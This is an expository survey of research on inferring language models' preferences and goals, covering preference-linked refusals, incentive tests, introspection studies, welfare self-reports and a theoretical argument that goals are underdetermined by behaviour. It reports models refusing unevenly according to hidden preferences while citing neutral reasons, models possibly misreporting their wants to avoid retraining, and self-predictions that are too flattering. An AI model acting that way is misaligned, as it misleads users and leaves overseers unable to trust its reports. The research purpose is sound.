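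In separate conversations, a simulated user asked which of two entities to donate to. The advice correlated with the stated preferences at 0.94 to 0.98, higher than the correlation between the two measures of preference. This is probably due more to the similar question format than to a stronger link between preferences and advice. Both the preferences and the advice come from choices between pairs, and "which do you prefer?" is close to "which should I give to?" when the options are causes. The prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences. Asking how to divide $100,000 was slightly less similar to the original question, and the correlations were still 0.80 to 0.91.

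The refusals are more interesting because nobody had asked the models which requests they would rather decline. When a model wouldn't advise on a pair, the software asked again, up to 100 times. All five models refused more often when the pair included entities they liked less, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. Three of the models usually explained that donating is a personal decision. They gave that reason in 96% to 99% of refusals about the entities they liked most, but in only 51% to 61% of refusals about the entities they liked least, where they appealed to neutrality more often. A user could not learn any of this from a single refusal or its explanation, because the pattern only appears over thousands of requests.

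Slama and colleagues tested whether the models' preferences affected their performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The prompt said the user was in a competition and would donate the winnings to a particular entity if the answers were right. Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred, with correlations of 0.55 and 0.64. Models A and E showed no clear relationship. Model D tended to be less accurate for entities it preferred, but this result met the study's significance threshold on only one of the two sets of questions.

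The correlation of 0.64 measures how consistently accuracy rose with preference, not how much it rose. Model C's accuracy went from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 extra correct answers out of 9,427. That difference would be hard to notice in ordinary use, but with that many questions for each entity, even a tiny effect can closely follow the preference ranking.

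The researchers also compared the model's five favourite entities with its five least favourite on longer tasks in which the model used software tools. They found no significant differences, but these tests could easily have missed one. On the 16 security challenges, each group of entities had only 400 runs. If a model solves 80% of the challenges, chance alone could typically shift the difference between the groups by up to about 3 percentage points, five times the size of the effect on BoolQ.

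Slama and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak effects on performance. Training a model to be helpful may push it to do well whoever benefits, which would outweigh any preference between causes. Or the preferences may be associations learned from text, strong enough to decide an answer about charities but with no influence on how hard the model works. If the first explanation is right, the preferences could affect performance more in a model with less helpfulness training. The study measured correlations and kept reasoning to a minimum, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

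### Offering a preferred outcome as a reward

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman, is the best test so far of whether fitted utilities act as incentives, meaning whether a model works better for something it says it wants. The study tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The rankings fitted to each model predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Sensibly, saving more people from the same country or religion almost always had a higher utility than saving fewer.

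Each model then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. In the prompt, each piece was a competition entry, and a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The two versions of each prompt differed only in that outcome, which came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version and the bottom third in the other. Three other language models compared each pair of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes, and could call a tie.

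If the preferences worked as incentives, entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. The table gives these results and several comparisons that help interpret them.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first version | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
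| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Request for effort against no request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist", and similar | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |
| Preferred outcome against the prompt that the effort request improved on | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |

The effort comparison makes the null result in the first row informative. On its own, that result could mean that the models didn't care about the prize, that they were already writing as well as they could, or that the judges couldn't recognise better work. In both versions of the effort comparison, success would fund care at a children's hospital, but only one version ended with a demand for more effort, such as an instruction not to produce "a default or merely adequate essay". That version won reliably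 in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve and the judges could see the improvement. In the last row of the table, preferred outcomes did no better than the same hospital prompt without the demand.

Ackerman's post describes what happens without such a check. The researchers first tried standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, but even a very forceful request for effort didn't raise the scores. On one programming test, models solved 57.7% of problems when a preferred outcome was at stake, 59.5% when a dispreferred outcome was at stake and 57.3% when no outcome was at stake. These figures provide little evidence about motivation, because nothing the researchers tried had changed performance on that test. The BoolQ results may have the same limitation, since Slama and colleagues didn't test whether a request for effort would raise the scores.

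The effort request can't show that the models registered the prize. To test this, Zhou and Ackerman used harmful outcomes, such as research into weapons aimed at particular ethnic groups. After they removed refusals, entries written for a harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against entries with nothing at stake. Text in the same part of the prompt as the prize could therefore change the quality of the work.

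*Do LLMs have desires* also looked for a weaker version of the expected effect. If the rewards were merely too small, the win rate should have risen as the gap in utility grew, but it didn't do so reliably. The pairs with the largest gaps had a win rate of 57.3%, but according to the paper, that came entirely from the policy outcomes and seems to reflect worse work for policies the models disliked. The models did no better work even when 1,000 lives could be saved than when nothing was at stake. Letting them reason before writing essays made no difference either.

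The texts also differed more with a request for effort than with a preferred outcome. With a request for effort, the incident reports were about 66 words longer on average, and the judges tended to prefer longer ones. With a preferred outcome, they were less than two words longer. Of 59 features the researchers tracked, 88% moved in the direction the judges favoured after the request for effort, compared with 52.5% for preferred outcomes, which is about what chance would produce.

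A small effect could still exist. The judges declared a tie on 4,535 of the 8,400 pairs in the main comparison, and Zhou and Ackerman left those out of the 51.2% win rate. Counting each tie as half a win for each side would bring the rate closer to 50%, but with so many ties, the judges could be missing a slight improvement. An effect as small as the one Slama and colleagues found on BoolQ would not show up in this comparison, so the two studies don't conflict.

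### What the null result leaves open

The prizes were lives saved and public policies. None was a benefit to the model, such as input into its own training, which a model may care about differently. The tasks were also short. A preference might influence a project lasting days, where the model repeatedly decides what to do next, more than an essay it writes in one go. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most advanced models because of the cost. They also had no human participants, who could have shown how much better people write when an essay prize goes to a cause they like.

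The models may also not have believed the offer. When a reader suggested this, Ackerman answered that harmful outcomes in the same prompts had changed the models' behaviour, and that their written reasoning showed belief much more often than suspicion. The first point is less convincing than the second, because a model trained to avoid anything connected with ethnic weapons might write worse text whenever a prompt mentions them, even if it didn't believe that its essay could fund them. The written reasoning, however, came from runs with reasoning switched on, unlike the main results.

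The comparison is also hard to interpret because a request for effort is an instruction, and these models are trained to follow instructions. The study doesn't show that any good outcome, measured or not, can improve their work. A model's preferences may not motivate it, or rewards of this kind may never do so because post-training has already tied its effort to what the user asks for. A researcher could look for one reward that improves the work and then check whether its place in the ranking matters. Until someone does, the result is about as much evidence against incentives in general as against fitted utilities.

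Zhou and Ackerman's results imply that a fitted utility shouldn't be read as a measure of how hard a model will work to bring something about. But a preference can leave effort unchanged and still determine what a model recommends. The models in their study ranked saving people from some countries well above saving people from others, and an AI that advises on where to send aid could apply that ranking without working any harder for it. The donation advice in the UK study is a mild example. Zhou and Ackerman therefore go too far in concluding that such rankings aren't evidence that the preferences affect behaviour elsewhere, and that disturbing preferences are not necessarily a safety concern.

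### Reading agreement and disagreement

Most patterns in these comparisons have at least two explanations, and the table suggests a way to distinguish them.

| Pattern | Possible explanations | What to try next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements predict choices and advice | One goal guides both, or the second task repeats the first question | Use a task that doesn't mention the want |
| Statements predict choices but not effort | The preference selects between options without motivating work, or training fixes the level of effort | Find a reward that does change effort, then vary how preferred it is |
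| Neutral statements, decisive choices | The model has no general ranking, or training discourages it from stating one | Allow neutral answers in both settings and report how often the model uses them |
| Behaviour runs against statements | The want is only talk, or the model has misjudged the situation | Ask what it believes will happen, and vary the instructions |
| Nothing changes behaviour | The want has no influence, or the test can't detect any influence | Add a request for effort |

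When a model's statements and behaviour disagree, its behaviour may be better evidence of what it wants, because a model can state a want without giving anything up. Ackerman recommends trusting behaviour as a general rule for evaluating language models. But the behaviour in these studies is also a response to a prompt. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, told the models to focus solely on the essay topic and not to mention the prize, so a model that cared about the prize could write the same essay as one that didn't. Tagliabue and Dung also have to assume that their models' choices reflect preferences and not a habit of pleasing people or a safeguard added by the developer.

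Post-training shapes both what a model says and what it does, so neither is a pure measure of its wants. When an employee follows a rule they dislike, their compliance doesn't show that they like the rule or that their complaints about it are insincere. Behaviour is more informative when the instructions leave the model some room to decide, and when the researcher varies the instructions to see which behaviour stays the same.

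For the late report, the researcher could run the task under three system prompts: one that puts the deadline first, one that puts accuracy first and one that mentions neither. If the assistant holds faulty reports only when told that accuracy comes first, the instruction is enough to explain its behaviour. If it also holds more faulty reports than sound ones under the other two prompts, and accepts longer delays for more serious errors, there is much stronger support for its stated preference for holding faulty reports.

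## Judging whether the model can report its own goals

An assistant could say that it wants to hold faulty reports, and then hold them, even if the statement was unrelated to the want. It might hold reports because post-training rewarded caution, and claim to want this because careful professionals write such sentences. If its developers trained it to deliver everything on time, its behaviour would change, but it might keep making the same claim. This possible mismatch matters most where nobody can observe the behaviour, as with rare emergencies or the model's wishes about its own future, because the researcher then has only the model's statements as evidence.

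### Other sources of "I want X"

Imitation is the simplest alternative explanation for a model's stated wants. Models learn from many texts where people and fictional AIs say what they want, so a model can state a plausible want without having it. To check for this, a researcher can ask the same questions about "a capable AI assistant" instead of "you". If the two sets of answers match, the answers about "you" contain nothing specific to the model.

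Post-training may also have taught the model what to say when someone asks about its wants. Near-identical answers across many conversations would suggest this, as would phrases from the developer's documents. A researcher with versions of the model from different stages of training could look for a stage at which the model's answers changed but its choices didn't.

A model sometimes just agrees with the questioner. Interviews with leading questions, like the ones Anthropic ran with Opus 5, test for this. If the model states a want only when the interviewer seems to hope for it, the want probably came from the interviewer.

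A role-played want belongs to a character the model is playing, so it should disappear when the researcher changes the persona. Its disappearance counts against the model's report only if the researcher is looking for a goal other than that character's.

Strategic answers are the hardest to detect. The model knows what it wants but says something else to get a result, such as avoiding retraining. A researcher can ask the same questions twice, telling the model once that its answers will affect its training and once that nobody will act on them, and then compare the answers. But the model may believe neither statement. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tried a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which the model says how many statements on a list are true of it without saying which. If adding a statement about harmful behaviour raises the count, the model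 has indirectly admitted to that behaviour. The technique revealed nothing that direct questions had missed, although they acknowledge that they can't fully separate ignorance from strategic misreporting.

### What a valid self-report requires

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) use "introspection" only for self-reports that are both faithful, meaning accurate, and grounded, meaning that they arise from the process they describe. Suppose developers trained an assistant to hold faulty reports and, separately, to say that it holds them. Its self-report would be faithful but not grounded. A researcher could detect this by training the behaviour away and checking whether the self-report changed too.

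A stricter standard also requires the report to be more accurate than an outsider's guess from the same evidence. Babu and colleagues summarise two papers from 2025 that disagree about whether this is necessary. Both discuss a model that infers its own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. For example, a model might write a paragraph, notice that the writing is erratic, and conclude that the temperature is high. Comşa and Shanahan accept such an inference, if correct, as a minimal case of introspection. Song, Lederman and colleagues reject it because anyone who read the paragraph could draw the same conclusion. They require the model's access to itself to be more reliable than an outsider's inference that uses the same amount of computation, and found that models reasoning about their temperature don't meet this requirement.

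The stricter standard is more useful for inferring a goal. If an outsider can do as well as the model from the same evidence, the researcher can ask the outsider instead, who has no stake in the answer and hasn't been trained in how to give it.

### Training in a preference and asking for it back

Early experiments on self-knowledge were encouraging. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, and each model predicted its behaviour better than other models could. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues further trained models to behave in a particular way, such as habitually making one kind of choice. The models could then describe this behaviour without being trained to describe it or seeing examples of it in the prompt.

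Blandfort and Pawar later trained four models on records of their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour, so each model was partly describing how it used to behave. The gains were narrow too, since training a model to predict its reply to a single prompt didn't help it predict its general tendencies.

Atkinson and colleagues used a method from 2025, devised by Plunkett and others, in which the researchers know the right answer because they put it there. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose products for 100 fictitious characters, such as Gregor Samsa buying a washing machine. Each character had five hidden weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the product. The utility of an option x was

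U(x) = p₁s₁(x) + p₂s₂(x) + p₃s₃(x) + p₄s₄(x) + p₅s₅(x)

where each p is a weight and each s gives the option's position in the range of that attribute, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. Suppose Samsa's weights are 100 for noise, −50 for price and 0 for everything else. A loud machine (0.9) at a middling price (0.5) scores 90 − 25 = 65, while a quiet (0.2) and cheap (0.1) one scores 20 − 5 = 15, so Samsa buys the loud one. Common sense can't help the model guess such preferences, because the researchers drew the weights at random.

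In training, the model saw only pairs of options and the correct choices. The researchers then estimated its weights from new choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights it had used. They could therefore compare trained, behavioural and reported weights for each character. The table gives the average correlations at two points in training.

| Training step | Trained and behavioural weights | Behavioural and reported weights |
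| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model was never trained to report the weights behind its choices, and it could choose correctly long before it could report them. Someone who tested it at step 1,000 would have concluded that it knew little about its own preferences. By step 3,000, its reports were far better than the guess of an outsider who saw only the question, since the question contained no choices to learn from.

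Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well but didn't learn to report the weights accurately. In the versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters, behavioural and reported weights were negatively correlated, and Atkinson and colleagues can't explain why.

To find out whether the accurate reports were grounded, the researchers examined where the network stored the preferences. A network processes text in a series of layers, and the preference information was five or six layers earlier at step 3,000 than at step 1,000. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if the preference is available early enough for later layers to use. They tested this on the 14-billion-parameter version, which couldn't report its preferences after they trained all 40 layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports were markedly more accurate.

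The researchers then trained 32 pairs of small add-ons to the 32-billion-parameter model. Both members of a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one used the model from step 1,000 and the other the model from step 3,000. For each add-on, they measured how much each of its parts contributed to choosing and to reporting. The similarity between the two patterns, where 1 is a perfect match, averaged 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones.

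As a causal check, they switched on only the parts of the add-on that mattered most for one task, then tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the add-on's effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports have a common cause.

However, every accurate reporter in this comparison used the step-3,000 model and every inaccurate one used the step-1,000 model, so longer training in general could explain some of the difference in similarity. The scores of the two groups also overlap, so a low score for a single model is weak evidence that its reports are inaccurate. And the preferences belonged to fictitious characters, each with five weights. The study shows that a model can report preferences it acquired through training, but not whether models can report the wants people usually ask them about.

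### Self-descriptions that fit any assistant

For most wants and tendencies, researchers have no trained weights to compare the model's reports with. They can still measure a behaviour and test whether the model predicts it better than an outsider does. Blandfort and Pawar did this with nine evaluations, on topics such as flattery, discrimination, lying under pressure and misuse of tools. They tested 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately.

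One evaluation measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each exam subject when a user objected. The model also predicted its own rates, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in, and that a capable AI assistant wouldn't either. The other models' average rates, which required no self-report from Llama, correlated at 0.37 with Llama's measured rates across subjects.

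The next table gives the average correlations across all the evaluations.

| Information in the question | Prediction about itself | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, same model asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | 0.28, a different model given the same record |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, same model asked about AI agents in general |

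More information helped, but the models used it no better than an outsider would. The difference in the last row could be chance. Other models' answers about themselves, averaged together, predicted a model's behaviour better (0.35) than its own answers did, but this comparison is a little unfair because averaging many answers removes noise. A fairer test compares each model's answers with every model's behaviour, one at a time. In that test, answers correlated at 0.27 with the behaviour of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behaviour of other models.

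This result would mean little if all models behaved alike, since there would be nothing specific for them to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated the model-specific share of the variation as

1 − (r/c)²

where r is the correlation between a model's rates and the average of the other models, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, the share is 56%. It was only about 4% for getting exam questions right, so a failure of self-knowledge there says little. For agents breaking company policies it was about 97%, and the models still didn't predict themselves well.

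When asked about "you", the models consistently predicted less harmful behavior than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when the prompt included the exact test questions. Frontier models' predictions about themselves weren't detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, although the data can't rule out a modest improvement.

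A person can know that they want to stand up to pressure and have no idea how often they give in, so predicting a rate is different from reporting a want. But a goal has to guide behaviour across situations, so a model that could report its goals accurately should also be able to predict some of its tendencies.

Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models may be able to report features of a single reply because the network represents them while producing it, whereas no single run represents how often something happens across many situations. Atkinson and colleagues' results complicate this, because their model learned to report each character's weights even though those also applied to many choices. A preference that the network stores in one place may be easier to report than a tendency produced by many separate habits. It isn't known which of these a model's ordinary wants resemble.

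### The transfer experiment in the Quine Test

A self-description might still contain information about the model that these predictions miss. Babu and colleagues tested this by giving the description to another model and checking whether that model then made the same choices as the one that wrote it. They named the test after the quine, a computer program that prints its own source code.

They used ten models from nine companies and research groups:

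1. Each model, the author, answered the 110 forced-choice questions under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant."
2. In a separate conversation, the author wrote a description of itself.
3. The researchers gave that description to another model, the reader, as its system prompt.
4. The reader answered the 110 questions, and the researchers compared its answers with the author's.

Fidelity measures how closely the reader's choices match the author's. It is 1 if both choose each option equally often on every question, and 0 if they always make opposite choices. If the author always picks A and the reader picks it three times in four, fidelity on that question is 0.86. A second run of the same model had an average fidelity of 0.979 to the first, and a different model with no description had about 0.89. A perfect description could therefore raise the reader's fidelity by about 0.09 on average.

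The table shows how much each kind of text changed the reader's fidelity to the author.

| Text given to the reader | Average change in fidelity |
| --- | --- |
| The author's 500-word description of itself | −0.018 |
| Unrelated prose of the same length | −0.010 |
| The author's choices on half of the questions, tested on the other half | −0.008 |
| The author's answers to all 110 questions | +0.097 |
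| A policy that the author had also been following | +0.198 |
| A self-description the author wrote while following the policy | +0.185 |

The first two rows cover 20 pairings of an author with a reader, and the rest cover six pairings within one group of three models.

The self-descriptions didn't help on average. The upper bound on the average gain, at 95% confidence, was below 0.01 for every version that went in the system prompt and 0.015 when the description went in the user's message. It also didn't help to make the descriptions longer, up to about 2,000 words, to tell the author what the text was for, or to instruct the reader to answer exactly as the described model would. A third model rewrote the descriptions over five rounds, using the reader's errors on other questions, but this produced no average gain either.

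Readers given the list of answers reached a fidelity of 0.955 to 0.960 in all three groups of models. This rules out the explanation that a prompt can't move a reader's choices far enough. But the list contained the answers to the test, so the result doesn't establish that readers can act on a general description.

The three policies that Babu and colleagues wrote, each about 150 words long, address that point. One favoured caution and human oversight, another autonomy and risk-taking, and the third maximising total welfare. A model following a policy made quite different choices from usual, and its self-description conveyed those choices almost as well as the policy did. On the same questions, the models' ordinary self-descriptions changed fidelity by −0.010.

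The gains from policies look larger than the gain from the full list of answers partly because readers had more room to improve. Their fidelity to the authors started at about 0.68 when the authors followed a policy, compared with 0.86 under the ordinary prompt.

The ordinary descriptions also changed readers' choices more than unrelated prose did, but mostly in directions that had nothing to do with the author. In 15 of the 20 pairings, the reader's choices ended up further from the author's than before. Even authors moved away from their usual choices when they read their own descriptions, with fidelity falling from 0.979 to 0.918. Reading other models' descriptions lowered fidelity nearly as much, to 0.926.

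### Why a failed transfer doesn't prove the description false

A true description can be too general to determine a model's choices. An assistant that says "I care about accuracy" may be right, but another model can't tell from that whether to hold a report for a 5% chance of error or only for a 20% chance. The model reading the description may also apply the same words differently. If a reckless model and a timid one are both told to be "fairly cautious", the first may become more careful and the second less so. Babu and colleagues accept that a failed transfer doesn't by itself show that the description is inaccurate.

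A successful transfer wouldn't prove introspection either. The authors under a policy had its text in their prompts, so they could describe their preferences by restating it, while an author describing its ordinary preferences had no such text to use. The difference between the two kinds of description could come from this, from the extra room for improvement, or from something about ordinary preferences that makes them hard to put into words.

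Another part of the study tests more directly whether models have special access to themselves. Babu and colleagues gave a model a record of its own choices, without saying whose they were, and asked it to describe the system that made them. They gave the same record to other models. When the first model then used each description as its system prompt, its fidelity to its usual choices was 0.852 with its own description and 0.846 with the others'. The model had no detectable advantage in describing itself, which agrees with what Blandfort and Pawar found about behavioural records.

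To test whether a model's self-description is true, a researcher can use it to predict the model's choices. The researcher can then compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of predictions based only on how AI assistants generally behave.

### What a numeric rating measures

Welfare assessments rely heavily on ratings, which look more precise than descriptions. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared ratings with probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. They used eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, each in 100 conversations of ten turns. At every turn, they asked the model to rate a state from 0 to 9, then removed the question and answer so that neither could affect later turns.

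If the rating reports how the model was doing during the conversation, it should follow the probe's reading from before the question, but it hardly did. Even among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relationship, the earlier reading explained only 2.0% of the variation in ratings. A reading taken after the question, just as the model began its answer, explained 13.6%. Over the ten turns, average ratings for wellbeing, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe readings fell.

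Asking the question typically moved the reading about three standard deviations from where it would have been after the user's real next message. A question about the length of the previous reply moved it just as far, so the emotional subject wasn't the cause. Both questions asked for only a number, which may partly explain the shift.

The ratings depend causally on these internal directions. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. But the rating was more closely related to its own state's probe than to any of the other three in only 9 of the 32. A rating of interest might therefore depend as much on focus or wellbeing as on interest, in which case it wouldn't be a valid report of interest, even though interest affects it.

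None of this improved with model size, though the largest model was far smaller than today's frontier systems. Probes are also imperfect measures, which could partly explain a weak relationship. But pushing activations along these probes usually changed the models' writing in the intended way, so the probes were probably measuring something relevant. The study was about feelings rather than goals, but an equivalent worry applies to an assistant's wants. Asking "How much do you want to check the figure, from 0 to 9?" may measure a state the question has just created.

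### Trained answers about welfare

Claude Opus 4.7 gave unusually positive answers about its own situation, and Anthropic's system card for the model discusses whether to believe them. According to *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, a summary by the commentator thezvi, the model rated its circumstances 4.5 out of 7, compared with 4 for Mythos Preview and lower ratings for earlier models. But Opus 4.7's internal emotion readings were about as positive as Mythos Preview's.

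The card, as thezvi quotes it, attributes part of the increase to the model turning questions about its own welfare into questions about users or safety. Anthropic says it can't tell whether this is healthy equanimity or "a trained disposition to set aside its own interests". In three further interviews, the model could read internal material, including a draft of the card. In at least two of these, the model objected that its tendency to disregard its own welfare was more concerning than the draft suggested.

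thezvi concludes that Opus 4.7 learned to give approved answers, and leans towards calling them lies. He points to its steady answers under two framings, one neutral and one so insistently positive that he thinks a sincere respondent would react differently. But steady answers are also what a settled view would produce. He does allow for the possibility that the model really has these preferences when someone is evaluating it.

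He has better evidence in the wording of the model's replies. Users noticed that Opus 4.7's replies about its situation closely echoed phrases from Anthropic's earlier system prompts. One user gave it the opening line of a text about model retirement and reported that all eight continuations expressed a similar attitude, while Opus 4.6's eight were completely different. This suggests that training shaped what the model says on the subject. It doesn't show that the model is insincere, since a patient can pick up a therapist's vocabulary and still describe their feelings honestly.

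Anthropic's Chris Olah replied that the company wants honest self-reports and that he knew of no training he would expect to damage them. Training could still affect them indirectly. A critic known as Janus, whom thezvi quotes, compares the situation to a school that starts scoring its pupils' mental health and whose pupils soon learn to smile. If a developer repeatedly keeps the training changes that improve welfare scores, it may select for cheerful answers without ever training on such answers.

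In 99% of interviews, Opus 4.7's answers included a warning that its self-reports might not be meaningful because they came from training. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a later model, Opus 5, described its reports as unreliable 97% of the time, citing an inability to introspect. These warnings may be correct, but they could also come from training, and because they accompany nearly every answer, they can't help a researcher tell reliable reports from unreliable ones.

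### How much weight to give each kind of report

A model's report deserves weight to the extent that the model would have said something else if the report were false. Suppose a contented model would say it is content 95% of the time and a discontented one 90% of the time. If we start with even odds, "I'm content" raises the probability of contentment only from 50% to 51%. A complaint is more informative. A discontented model would complain 10% of the time and a contented one 5%, so a complaint raises the probability of discontent from 50% to 67%.

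The same reasoning applies to harmful behaviour. Models tend to describe themselves too favourably, so an admission should usually count for more than a denial, unless the question suggested the answer. When Opus 4.7 objected to the idea of being trained to give positive self-reports, it was answering a question about what Anthropic might do in future, and the draft it had read already raised the concern. Its objection is therefore weaker evidence than the same objection would have been in a neutral interview.

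The table applies this reasoning to the main kinds of report.

| Kind of report | Weight it deserves | What would justify more |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A preference that researchers trained in and checked | High for that model and preference | Accurate reports after the preference changes |
| A prediction of how often it would do something | About as much as a guess about AI assistants in general, with denials of harm discounted | Better predictions than other models make from the same evidence |
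| A general description of its values | Useful for finding wants to test, but no substitute for measured choices | Specific claims that predict its choices |
| A numeric rating of a state | Low for the state before the question | A close match with an internal measure taken before the question |
| Reassurance about its own welfare | Very low if training favours reassurance | Similar answers from versions without that training |
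| An unprompted complaint about its own welfare | Moderate, as a reason to investigate | The same complaint in neutral interviews, and choices that fit it |

In the late report example, "I want to avoid harm" deserves little weight because almost any assistant would say it. "I'd accept a two-hour delay for a doubtful total but not for a doubtful footnote" is better evidence if other assistants give different limits. The researcher can also check it against what the assistant does.

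## Why consistent answers can leave the goal undetermined

Several goals may fit an assistant's answers and choices even if every earlier check succeeds. Those checks test whether one utility function fits the answers, whether the fit holds across contexts, whether the assistant acts on that function, and whether its self-reports predict its choices.

For example, an assistant that picks the honest option in every test may want to be honest, to get the tester's approval, or to give the answers that training rewarded. If testers like honesty and training rewarded it, all three goals lead to the same choices. The following case is one where they would lead to different choices.

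Suppose a user asks an assistant whether the total in a report is right. The assistant has checked and found that it is wrong. The user calculated the total himself and would be delighted to hear that it is right. In training, graders gave the highest marks to cautious replies about figures, regardless of the facts.

| Goal | Answer to the user |
| --- | --- |
| Be honest | The total is wrong |
| Be approved of by the person asking | The total is right |
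| Give the answers that training rewarded | I can't be sure, so please have someone check it |

The test can fail if the assistant recognises it as a test. An assistant that wants the researcher's approval will then answer honestly, because the researcher hopes for an honest answer.

If the assistant says the total is wrong and doesn't suspect a test, that is strong evidence against the other two goals. But the answer also fits narrower goals, such as being honest only when someone could check. Rajcic and Søgaard call this the problem of granularity in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025). They ask whether a mouse that runs towards cheese wants that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry. One can always add another condition to a goal, so no finite series of tests excludes every alternative. The researcher has to decide which alternatives would matter in practice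 and test those.

### Splitting behaviour into a goal and a planner

A good test can separate honesty from approval because the two lead to different behaviour somewhere. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, identified a harder problem, which remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. They describe an agent with three mathematical objects:

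- a policy π, which gives the agent's action in each situation;
- a reward function R, which represents the agent's goal by giving each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1;
- a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's skills, biases and mistakes.

A planner p turns the agent's reward function R into its policy π, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and wants to find R. But every possible R is compatible with π, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Without assumptions about the planner, the agent's behaviour therefore doesn't rule out any goal.

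Armstrong and Mindermann construct three pairs of a planner and a reward function that fit any policy π. The planner p_π always produces π, and the greedy planner p_g takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The reward function R_π gives 1 to the action that π takes and 0 to every other action. The table shows these pairs for an assistant that holds back faulty reports and delivers sound ones.

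| Planner and reward | What it implies about the assistant |
| --- | --- |
| (p_π, 0) | It has no goal, only a fixed habit |
| (p_g, R_π) | It wants to take exactly these actions and always succeeds |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | It wants to avoid exactly these actions and always fails |

The minus sign in front of a planner means that it treats every goal as its opposite, so (−p)(R) = p(−R). If we reverse both the planner and the reward, the two reversals cancel:

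(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π

If a goal and a way of acting on it together fit an assistant's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits equally well. For example, if the assistant behaves as though it wants accurate reports and pursues them competently, its behaviour also fits with wanting inaccurate reports and always acting against that want.

The utility functions that researchers fit to forced choices have the same ambiguity. In the Thurstonian model, the respondent picks the option with the higher random draw. Suppose we replace every mean utility with its negative and have the respondent pick the lower draw. The chance of choosing x over y is then

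Φ( (−μ(y) − (−μ(x))) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

which is the original formula. With means of 1.0 and 0.2 and variances of 0.5, both versions predict that x wins 79% of the time. They also have the same held-out accuracy, so a high score is no evidence for one over the other.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward. Running the planner on the reward is a short extra step that turns any fitting pair into the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are about as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so a sensible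 explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple.

They also argue that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the three in the table. It would have to account for the size of each bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They support this with examples, not a proof. The result about reversed pairs is more secure because it doesn't depend on this argument.

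Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the right explanation is one character long. The result therefore assumes a "reasonable" language, a term nobody has defined precisely. Counting running time as well as length doesn't solve the problem.

*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to the paper, compares this with two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions, so no data can distinguish them. Either theory works for making predictions, but the choice between goals matters to anyone who wants to act on them. Someone who wants to give the assistant what it wants would correct errors under one interpretation and leave them in under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a proof that for any policy a helper follows, however cautious, there is some goal by which its loss is at least half the worst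 possible loss.

### What extra assumptions can do

Hardly anyone would believe that the assistant wants inaccurate reports and acts against this want every time. Yet both interpretations fit the data equally well. Rejecting one of them therefore takes what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, about which goals are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They infer that people share such assumptions, because people often agree about what someone else wants.

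The most common assumption is that agents make random mistakes but choose better options more often than worse ones. The Thurstonian model and the conditional logit both avoid the reversed interpretation by assuming this. The assumption works badly when mistakes are systematic. If an assistant always overlooks errors in footnotes, a researcher who treats its mistakes as random may conclude that it doesn't care about footnotes. One remedy is to assume a specific bias, such as short-sighted planning, and estimate the bias and the goal together.

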